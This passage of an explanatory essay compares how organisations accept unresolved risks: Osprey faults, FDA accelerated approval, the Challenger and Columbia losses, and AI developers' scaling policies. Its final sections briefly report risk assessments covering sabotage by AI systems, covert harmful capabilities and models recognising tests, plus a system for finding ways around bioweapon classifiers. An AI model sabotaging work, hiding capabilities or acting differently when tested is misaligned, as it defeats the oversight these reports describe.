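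GAO's data support part of Laird's defence. Of 242 causes reported for serious Osprey accidents, 138 were human errors during operations and 73 were equipment failures. In most years GAO ranked the Marine version among the ten worst of 21 aircraft types, which only puts it in the worse half. The programme's staff pointed out that the Osprey's parts are expensive, so the same damage can put an accident in a higher class than it would on a cheaper aircraft. But Laird's defence doesn't extend to the Air Force's version, which had the highest accident rate of 37 types in five of the nine years that GAO compared.

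GAO's first recommendation asks the programme to deal with training and maintenance problems alongside faults in the aircraft, so Laird is less convincing when he says that GAO treated them as secondary. GAO complained that the programme had excluded these problems from its risk process because each service controls its own personnel and training. Crews and mechanics had raised them as top safety concerns, but nobody in the joint programme was required to analyse or resolve them.

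Accident rankings don't explain why known faults went unresolved for a decade. Laird considers the clutch problem effectively closed because the services now replace clutches every 800 flight hours. That interim measure does seem to help, but the lasting repair is a new assembly that the services don't expect to start fitting until late 2027.

### Medicines approved on a promise

Drug regulators use deadlines for a different unresolved risk, that a medicine doesn't work. A company normally has to show the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a drug helps patients live longer or feel better. That can take years, and during the AIDS epidemic patients were dying while they waited. In 1992 the FDA created accelerated approval for serious diseases. It lets a company sell a drug based on an early sign, such as shrinking tumours, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. In return,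 the company has to run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if the trial fails or the company doesn't pursue it diligently.

Taking a drug before it is known to work can be worthwhile for a patient who has run out of treatments. If the drug turns out not to work, though, patients will have suffered its side effects for nothing, and some may have passed up a better treatment.

Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024), writing in the medical journal *JAMA*, checked what became of cancer drugs approved this way. They followed 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for one drug and one use, for more than five years:

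- The FDA had converted 29 (63%) to regular approval.
- Companies or the FDA had withdrawn 10 (22%).
- The remaining 7 (15%) were still awaiting a decision after a median of 6.3 years.

More than five years after approval, only 20 of the 46 cancer drugs had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or have a better quality of life. At least nine of the 29 drugs given regular approval therefore lacked this evidence. Instead, the FDA often accepted evidence that a drug delayed the cancer's growth, which may or may not lead to a longer life. Some of the other 26 drugs may still help patients in these ways, since some trials were unfinished and others measured something else.

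The deadlines for the trials were weak. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found 104 drug applications with accelerated approval and unfinished confirmatory trials. In 35 of them, at least one trial was past its original completion date. Withdrawal could also be slow when a company resisted. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019. The FDA proposed withdrawing approval in 2020, but the manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed approved until April 2023.

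Companies have a financial reason to delay the trial. If a drug earns $100 million a year and there is a 40% chance that the trial will fail and end its sales, each year of delay is worth an average of $40 million to the company (0.4 × $100 million), plus what it saves by paying for the trial later. Approval also makes the trial harder to run, because patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a study that might give them something else.

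The Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which Congress passed in December 2022, addresses both problems. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. It must set conditions for the trial by the time of approval, which can include recruitment targets and a completion date, and companies must report progress about every six months. A company that fails to pursue the trial diligently now breaks the law, and the FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug's approval.

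In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA said a trial is "under way" if it has a realistic completion date, the company's progress makes that date believable, and recruitment has begun. The FDA said it would generally require this before approval, with some flexibility for rare diseases. A trial that has started is much more likely to finish than one the company has only promised. The law's effect will not be clear for several more years, because most trials for drugs approved since 2023 need that long to produce results.

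### Which deadlines bind

The systems differ most in what happens if everyone does nothing when the date arrives.

| | What happens if nobody acts | Who gains from delay |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum equipment list | The aircraft may not fly. | The airline, for a few days. After that it loses the use of the aircraft. |
| Davis-Besse | The plant keeps running unless the NRC orders it to stop. | The plant's owner. |
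| V-22 Osprey | The aircraft keeps flying under restrictions. | The services, which keep their aircraft and can spend the money elsewhere. |
| Accelerated approval | The drug stays on sale unless the FDA starts to withdraw it. | The manufacturer, if the trial might fail. |

An airliner with a category C fault must stop flying after ten days if the fault hasn't been repaired, and no one has to prove that flying longer would be dangerous. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had to use incomplete evidence to justify an order that the company was resisting, and the FDA faced the same task with Makena. The 2022 law makes it easier for the FDA to act, but a drug still doesn't come off the market automatically when its trial is overdue.

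Limits are also easier to keep in the airline system. Its list covers faults that mechanics know how to repair, usually with a part they can order, and an expired limit grounds one aircraft out of many. A deadline could not have ensured that engineers understood the Osprey's clutch by a given date. If all 429 Ospreys had to stop flying on a date set years earlier, commanders would press for an extension and probably get it. An automatic stop is also a poor choice when a trial is running a few months late and the drug may be keeping patients alive.

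When nobody can promise a date for a repair, a programme can set a limit on exposure to the risk instead. In 2023 the Osprey programme set a maximum number of flight hours for the assembly that contains the clutch. Mechanics must replace an assembly when it reaches the limit, whether or not engineers have finished the new design. NAVAIR found that the dangerous clutch failures had continued until the limit took effect, 13 years after the programme first saw the problem.

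## How repeated acceptance turns a warning into routine

A risk can stay on an official list for years, as on the Osprey, and still lose people's attention a little more with each use that ends well. The usual sequence has five steps:

1. An anomaly appears, such as a scorched seal that the design never allowed for.
2. Engineers analyse it, and managers accept it for the next use.
3. The next use ends safely.
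4. People treat the safe outcome as evidence that the analysis was right.
5. The worst damage so far becomes the new limit, and reviewers compare the next anomaly with that limit instead of the original standard.

Heavier damage raises a limit set this way, but lighter damage doesn't lower it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. In *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, a summary of that research, Vaughan (1997) says the critical decision was the first, when engineers expected no damage to the seals, found some and judged it acceptable. Each later decision looked unremarkable by comparison.

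### Challenger's seals

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle off the ground. Morton Thiokol, a company in Utah, built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments. The primary ring was meant to hold back the burning gas, and the secondary ring was a backup. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, neither NASA nor Thiokol expected hot gas to touch the rings.

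In 1977 a pressure test showed that the joint opened slightly as the pressure rose instead of closing, which could leave the backup ring with nothing to press against. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable", but Thiokol didn't expect significant problems. Five years later Marshall accepted that the backup ring was unreliable and reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so an official at headquarters signed a waiver in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Several of the managers involved still assumed that the backup ring would work in all but the worst cases, and they kept using it as a reason to fly even though the new classification meant they could not rely on it.

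Meanwhile the damage got worse. The field joints in this table are the ones workers assembled at the launch site, and the nozzle joint is at the bottom of the booster.

| Flight | What engineers found afterwards | How managers dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring in a field joint. | They did not raise it at the next flight's readiness review. |
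| February 1984 | Primary rings in two joints had eroded. | They accepted it, because they expected at most 0.090 inches of erosion and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test. |
| January 1985 | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas got past primary rings and heated a secondary ring. | They called the risk acceptable, citing the short exposure and the backup ring. |
| April 1985 | In a nozzle joint, the primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. The secondary ring had also eroded. | They imposed a launch constraint and then waived it for every flight. |
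| October 1985 | Gas got past primary rings in two field joints at 75°F. | They did not mention it at the next flight's top-level review. |

The 1984 argument left a margin of only about 5%, and its predicted maximum of 0.090 inches assumed that the primary ring would seal. On the April 1985 flight, a primary ring in the nozzle joint didn't seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, that if the analysis had failed for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joints was suspect too. Mulloy replied that his staff had traced the failure to a leak check done at too low a pressure. Putty in front of the rings had held back the air, so the check missed a ring that wasn't sealing.

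The remedy was a leak check at higher pressure, which Marshall already used on the field joints. The check forced air through the putty and left holes that could direct jets of hot gas onto the rings. NASA and Thiokol knew this, but thought it more important to be sure that each ring was in position. The engineers therefore predicted more erosion, and Vaughan argues that its frequency in 1985 reassured them because it seemed to confirm that they understood the joint.

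### A launch constraint that stopped nothing

Under Marshall's rules, a launch constraint stayed in force until engineers had solved the problem or had sufficient reason to think it wouldn't occur on the next flight. Mulloy imposed the constraint in July 1985 and waived it for six flights in a row. The two levels of shuttle management above Marshall apparently never learned of it.

Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a constraint required his team to show, before each flight, that the latest damage was within their "experience base". But every damaged booster that came back added to that base, so the team had to review the problem each time without a fixed standard to judge it by.

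The repair was slow. NASA asked for a formal review of the joints in April 1984 and received the final briefing 16 months later. The briefing called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joints "most critical" but concluded that it was safe to keep flying. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a manager at Thiokol, began a report on the repair team with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

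In December Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol's Brian Russell requested closure of the O-ring problem, though the redesign was unfinished. When the Commission's chairman asked him why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy testified that this was a clerical error, and that the constraint didn't come up in Challenger's readiness review because of it.

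### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters expected a very cold night in Florida, which would leave the joints at about 31°F at launch. The joints had to seal within a fraction of a second, and Thiokol had reason to worry that cold rubber would respond too slowly. In bench tests the year before, engineers had squeezed an O-ring between plates and then moved the plates apart to imitate the joint opening. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained it after ten minutes.

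That evening 34 people at three sites discussed the problem by telephone. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature of any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, but added that he wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the shuttle might then have to wait until April. Somebody pointed out that gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. NASA staff asked Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer most worried about the cold, to quantify his concern, and he said he couldn't.

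Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Then Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided that Thiokol would now recommend launching. Nobody told the shuttle programme's two top officials or the launch director that Thiokol had objected. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

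Lund told the Presidential Commission that he changed his mind because the usual roles had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that the booster was ready to fly, but that night its engineers tried to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. No honest analysis could have proved that. As the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly, a proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong, since five of them held. If only proof of failure can stop a launch, it will go ahead even with a one-in-eight chance of killing the crew.

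### What the temperature record showed

The participants looked at temperature that night, but they compared only the seven flights on which field-joint rings had been damaged. The coldest, at 53°F, had three incidents, but one of the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the rest had one each. Plotted against temperature, the points formed a rough U with no clear trend. Cherry's *Challenger*, a teaching note from the University of Waterloo, reprints the 1989 explanation by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley that the flights without damage were missing from the plot because people felt those flights contributed no information about temperature.

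They contributed most of it. Engineers had recovered the boosters from 23 flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, against three of the 19 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, and the seven damaged flights were spread at random over the 23, the chance that all of the four coldest would be among them is:

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) = 1/253

This slightly overstates the case, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the data. Even so, anyone with a list of the flights could have done the calculation in a few minutes.

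Estimating the risk at 31°F is much harder because it means extrapolating to 22 degrees below the coldest previous launch. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a curve to the 23 flights and put the chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at at least 13%. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced their estimate to about 2%.

The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure*, an appendix to a review of NASA's methods after the accident, shows how such a figure can arise. Let p be the chance of erosion in the primary ring of one field joint and t the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. With the leak-check pressure in use at the time, the fitted curve is:

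ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 8.3 − 0.17t

This gives a 1% chance of erosion per joint at 75°F, 33% at 53°F and 95% at 31°F, though the last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 100%. Erosion alone doesn't destroy a shuttle. In the flight record, gas got past an eroded primary ring about 29% of the time, and in 29% of those cases it also eroded the secondary ring. Multiplying these two rates by the 95% chance of erosion at 31°F gives about an 8% chance per joint that the secondary ring erodes. An eroded secondary ring had never failed, so the National Academies left that probability unspecified. If it was one in four, each joint had about a 2% chance of failing, and the chance that at least one of the six joints would fail was about 11%.

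The reviewers offered this only to illustrate a method. It draws on the same flights as the 1989 estimate, so the two don't confirm each other. But they also found that once they accounted for temperature, leak-check pressure had no clear effect on erosion in the field joints. The leak check had given NASA and Thiokol a plausible explanation for the damage, which may have kept them from looking for another.

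The 24 earlier flights had all returned safely, but even if each flight had a 4% chance of disaster, there would be a 38% chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA was reluctant to reason this way. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby: "Statistics don't count for anything."

### Did anyone break the rules?

The Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at Marshall's urging, against the views of its own engineers, "to accommodate a major customer". It also accused Marshall of trying to contain serious problems internally. Feynman compared the decisions to Russian roulette, saying that each time NASA got away with a flight, it lowered its standards a little for the next.

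Vaughan expected to find misconduct but concluded that the launch was a mistake. She found that the Thiokol engineers who protested that night had themselves repeatedly recommended flying with damaged seals. By her account, some engineers favoured the launch, and all but two thought the case against it was flawed. She also doubts that managers knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule, because they could have waited until the afternoon, when forecasters expected 40 to 50°F. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she rejects Feynman's comparison and says that engineering analysis and later successful flights had convinced people that it was safe.

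She acknowledges that there was pressure. NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as a service that would largely pay for itself, so everyone knew that the schedule mattered. In NASA's engineering culture, stopping a launch required numbers, and the schedule left no time for the tests that would have supplied them. A hunch like Boisjoly's could not outweigh an existing calculation in favour of flying.

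Vaughan's account explains the years before 1986 better than the Commission's does, because it is hard to believe that dozens of engineers knowingly risked a crew on flight after flight. Her account is less convincing about the night before the launch, when Lund changed his recommendation within half an hour although nothing new had emerged about how the joint behaved at 31°F. Mason says the managers had considered a test showing that a ring with 0.125 inches cut out of it could still seal, but that test did not cover cold rubber. Boisjoly accepted that managers had a right to overrule him, but thought they were under heavy pressure.

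Vaughan also writes that NASA's managers followed every rule for launch decisions. This may be true of the readiness reviews, but the Commission found that Marshall hadn't told the next level of management about launch constraints, as a separate rule on reporting problems required.

### Columbia

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle after accepting a different kind of damage. On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

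The original design requirements did not allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle, but foam had been doing so since the early flights. Technicians repaired the damaged tiles each time, and the shuttle flew again. Managers gradually came to see the strikes as an accepted risk and a maintenance job between flights rather than a threat to the vehicle. They called damage that resembled earlier damage "in-family", a term that served the same purpose as Mulloy's "experience base".

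In October 2002, on shuttle flight STS-112, a large piece of foam from the same area of the tank dented one of the boosters. Managers could have classed this as an in-flight anomaly, which would have brought a stricter review before the next launch. Instead they asked the tank's engineers for a study. At the next flight's readiness review, they accepted an argument that the tank was safe to fly and that the foam added no new risk. The study's deadline slipped until after Columbia took off.

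Film of Columbia's launch showed the strike, and engineers asked for military images of the wing in orbit. Investigators later counted three separate requests, but none produced a picture. Managers wanted to know whether the images were a firm requirement, but the engineers couldn't show that the damage was dangerous without seeing it. Like Thiokol's engineers in 1986, they were expected to prove the shuttle was unsafe.

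Vaughan worked on the Columbia investigation. At a lunch after the report came out, a woman in tears told her, "I can't believe we did this again", according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

### Why a lucky escape feels like a success

Some of this happens in individual judgement, without organisational pressure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people react to near misses, events where chance helped to prevent a failure. In the first experiment, students and people working for NASA rated the manager of a space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck or failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed.

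In further experiments, participants chose between a riskier and a safer course for a vehicle on Mars. In one experiment, everyone saw the same data on failures, but Dillon and Tinsley gave one group an extra paragraph about earlier near misses. People with near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier course. They felt safer, although the statistical risk was the same.

The participants in these experiments had no crew at risk and no technical record to study, so the results show a tendency in judgement but not how much it affected NASA's reviews.

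The effect depends on how people describe the escape. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen took fewer precautions the next time, but the effect weakened and people took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The damaged nozzle joint of April 1985 can be described either way. The backup ring held, but the primary ring had failed completely and hot gas was eroding the backup, the only seal left.

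### Practices that might stop the slide

Most evidence on prevention comes from accidents where a safeguard was missing or weak, so it shows what fails more clearly than what works.

**Each anomaly should prompt a fresh decision on whether to accept the risk.** The six waivers show that a new signature is not enough. The same manager imposed and lifted the constraint, and the Commission found no system that made all levels of management consider waivers. Reviewers also compared the damage with earlier damage, when they should have compared it with the original requirement that no hot gas reach the rings, with every previous exception listed beside it. The record also has to keep its key details as it passes up to senior managers. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that mentioned the cold was cut to a single chart that left it out by the time it reached headquarters.

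One safeguard is to set a limit in advance, with a required response when it is exceeded. NASA had a predicted maximum for O-ring erosion, but exceeding it did not require anyone to stop flights, whereas an airliner is grounded when a repair is overdue. The limit also needs to be explicit about what it covers. On the night before the Challenger launch, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative in Florida, argued that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. NASA's Lawrence Mulloy replied that this figure applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which was 55°F, and not to the joints. A temperature limit for the joints, agreed well before the launch, would have settled the dispute. Choosing the limit is difficult because a strict one stops harmless flights and people soon learn to waive it, while a loose one takes effect too late.

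A review should include someone with no stake in the schedule. The Presidential Commission found that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference, and that the team managing the countdown didn't include one. NASA set up a separate safety office after the accident. Yet the Columbia investigators found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam and said little, and that they relied on funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. Starliner's technical advisers also had a formal role and felt ignored. An independent reviewer therefore probably needs a separate budget, access to the original data and the power to delay a launch. Such a reviewer might have made a difference in 1986, because the launch director testified that he wouldn't have launched below 53°F had he known of the concern, although that was easy to say after the accident.

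**Reporting near misses as near misses** is the only one of the four supported by experiments, and it takes almost no effort. A report can state which protections failed, which one held and how much of it was left. The experiments show that such a description changes what people choose in a scenario. It is less clear whether it still works on a team that has read 20 such reports and seen 20 safe returns, which is when a programme would need it most.

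## The rules AI developers set for releasing with open risks

The first safety policies of the AI companies set a limit that would force them to stop, whereas NASA had no such limit for seal damage. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. If tests showed that a model had crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to put specified safeguards in place or, if it couldn't, pause development or release. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

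### Treating a model as dangerous without proof

The rule is simple to apply as long as someone can tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons, so it applied the stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, without having established that Opus 4 needed them. These safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that screen prompts and answers for dangerous content, and protections against theft of the model's weights. OpenAI took a similar precaution two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on the web.

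Under this precaution, the safeguards apply until the developer shows that a model is below the threshold, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the booster would fail. This rule is good when the safeguards are affordable, as these were. Anthropic says in its announcement of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost but might not manage the next levels alone. It cites a report by the think tank RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

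Anthropic also learned less from the tests than it had hoped. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

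The threshold for automating AI research has the same problem. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

### How Anthropic accepts a risk now

Anthropic rewrote the policy that month. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers four threats:

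- known types of chemical and biological weapons
- new types of such weapons
- sabotage by the AI systems themselves
- AI that automates research

For each threat, staff describe the evidence and the safeguards and assess the residual risk. They then explain in a "risk-benefit determination" whether the benefits justify the risks.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, give final approval. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that will control a majority of board seats (The Standard, *Who controls powerful AI?*, 2026). If a marginal-risk argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. Anthropic must then describe how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own, how the comparison affected its assessment, the benefits of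 continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's process has much of what a good risk acceptance needs, including named signatories, written reasons and a date for the next review. Its timing is weaker than the US military's, which requires somebody to accept a risk before anyone is exposed to it, because Anthropic's schedule for risk reports isn't tied to its releases. If the company releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks at release. If only its own staff use the model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model poses significantly greater risks. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployments, but outsiders may not see the reasoning until staff have been using the model for weeks.

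Outside review is compulsory only if a model has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report omits information readers need to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request a review.

Anthropic also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. It calls these public goals rather than hard commitments, so a missed date doesn't stop a release. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that Anthropic met one of the goals almost three months early when, in October, it completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons classifiers.

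### Why the commitment to pause went

The new policy no longer contains the general commitment to pause if safeguards are inadequate. Anthropic's main reason is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others carry on, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet. A second reason is that the old rule gave the company a motive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

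The old commitment always had exceptions. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version had a broader exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. But many people understood the commitment as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz says the change broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions.

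Williams and Freund think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. In their view, a pause would have been a believable warning because of what Anthropic would have given up, while a report in which the company calls the risk too high but justifies the release anyway would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will copy the looser commitments without adding the risk reports. They argue that if the problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

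They are still mildly in favour, because they would rather have an honest policy than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They argue that if Anthropic had kept the pledge and used the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its releases added little risk. This is true, but the new policy doesn't remove that incentive. It requires more signatures and more explanation, but a marginal-risk argument can still justify going ahead.

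The dispute continued into October 2026, when Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, included the new policy in a list of criticisms of Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the policy as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also listed safety decisions that had cost the company money, including biological filters so strict that they obstruct legitimate biologists and a delay of several months in the general release of its Mythos-class models. These decisions are evidence that Anthropic will pay for safety, but they don't show what it would do if a pause threatened its position at the front of the field.

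Anthropic still promises to delay if it has a model that can automate research, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic also promises to match their overall level of protection, and to delay until it does.

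Anthropic can also move the thresholds. It revised its definition of automated research in April and July 2026 and its threshold for new biological weapons in May. One test for automated research is now whether the overall pace of AI progress has doubled, with AI as a plausible cause. If AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall pace constant, the model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic chose this test because it wants to detect the start of runaway acceleration, which is a defensible reason, and it publishes every change. But a threshold protects best when it is harder to change than to meet, and NASA's engineers also had plausible reasons each time they revised what they would tolerate.

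### What the first risk reports concluded

In its first risk report, in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, the risks from sabotage and known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from new weapons as low but very uncertain. It concluded that the benefits of its work outweighed the risks, because the risks were low and because staying at the front of the field let it develop safety methods and inform policymakers. It called its effect on the speed of AI development a difficult caveat. It also said that if the risks rose, it might have to rely more on its account of the benefits.

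In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of harm from misaligned AI to low. It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

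Most of the ratings are in words, so they are hard to compare with any limit. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), Mowshowitz gives some of the numbers behind the August report for new biological weapons. Anthropic estimates a 1 to 10% chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon, a 1 to 10% chance that it succeeds, and a 5 to 20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The overall range, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, would be consistent with about ten such groups.

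That is the chance of the catastrophe itself, and AI would account for only part of it. But if AI raised the highest estimate, 0.2% a year, by a tenth, it would add a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year. If the attack killed 100 million people, that would mean 20,000 expected deaths annually. Many people wouldn't call this risk low. Mowshowitz thinks the estimates are too optimistic, particularly for accidental releases.

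A risk rating also depends on whether the safeguards are running. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not screen conversations on some contractors' platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The system had marked the traffic as internal use, and about 50,000 people were involved. So when Anthropic rated the risk in February, it was relying on a safeguard that was partly off. The company disclosed this in August and called the biological risk low rather than very low. It was rightly most worried that there might be similar gaps it hadn't found.

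### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release. One with "Critical" capability needs them during development as well. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A group of internal experts reviews the evidence and advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process. Axios reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

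OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It promises to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's, which prevents two companies from copying each other's lowest standard, although each could still move closer to it.

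Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company reviews a safety case before releasing it, and an internal governance body has to find the remaining risk acceptable. For advanced AI research capabilities, the review also covers large-scale internal use. Google also notes that some safeguards benefit society much less if other developers don't adopt them.

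At all three companies, whoever accepts the risk works for the developer that wants to release the model or sits on its board. The rules differ mainly in what they let a company do in response to a rival's behaviour. Anthropic can continue despite a high risk across the industry if it explains why and obtains the extra approvals. OpenAI can weaken its safeguards only under the conditions above, though it decides whether it has met them.

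### When "others already do it" is a good reason

The marginal-risk argument is strongest when one source of harm can replace another. Suppose a rival has published a model that helps anyone make a known poison, and thousands of people have downloaded it. A second model with the same ability adds very little risk, since a poisoner needs only one. This assumes that the first model is as capable and as easy to use as the second, and that nobody can withdraw it, which is true of downloaded weights but not of a model on a company's own servers.

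The argument hardly works for dangers that come from each company separately. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 1% chance per year that its own AI sabotages its work and causes a catastrophe. The total risk is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. Without the fifth developer it would be 3.9%. The fifth adds almost its full 1% even though four others are already taking the same risk, so a rival's record doesn't excuse a company's own risk of sabotage.

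Even for replaceable harms, the argument fails if every developer relies on it. Suppose two companies can each release a dangerous feature. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is zero if neither does, 10% if one does and 12% if both do. Each company expects the other to go ahead, so each counts only the two percentage points its own release would add, and both release. Their estimates add up to four percentage points, but the public faces a 12% chance of catastrophe each year.

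Each company may be right about the other, but both are wrong to treat the other's decision as fixed when it depends partly on their own. Anthropic defines the argument in terms of risks "unavoidably posed" by other systems, and a model that a competitor has only planned doesn't meet that description. In its February report, the company also acknowledged that it may speed up its rivals, who can train on its models' outputs, learn from its methods and attract investment because of its success. Anthropic could therefore have created some of the risk that it might cite as already existing.

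A useful check is to estimate the risk if every developer behaved the same way. In the example, that risk is 12%, and neither company could present its release as minor. Anthropic did this in its February report, estimating the risk if all developers had models and practices like its own. It has also promised to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. This is the best feature of its approach to marginal risk, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop if the estimated risk is too high.

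### Safety cases for systems that keep changing

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is close to a safety case. Its contents page lists eight claims about misalignment that together support the rating. The first is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm while hiding it. Others are that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that harm from known problems is likely to be mitigated. A section on limitations covers the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

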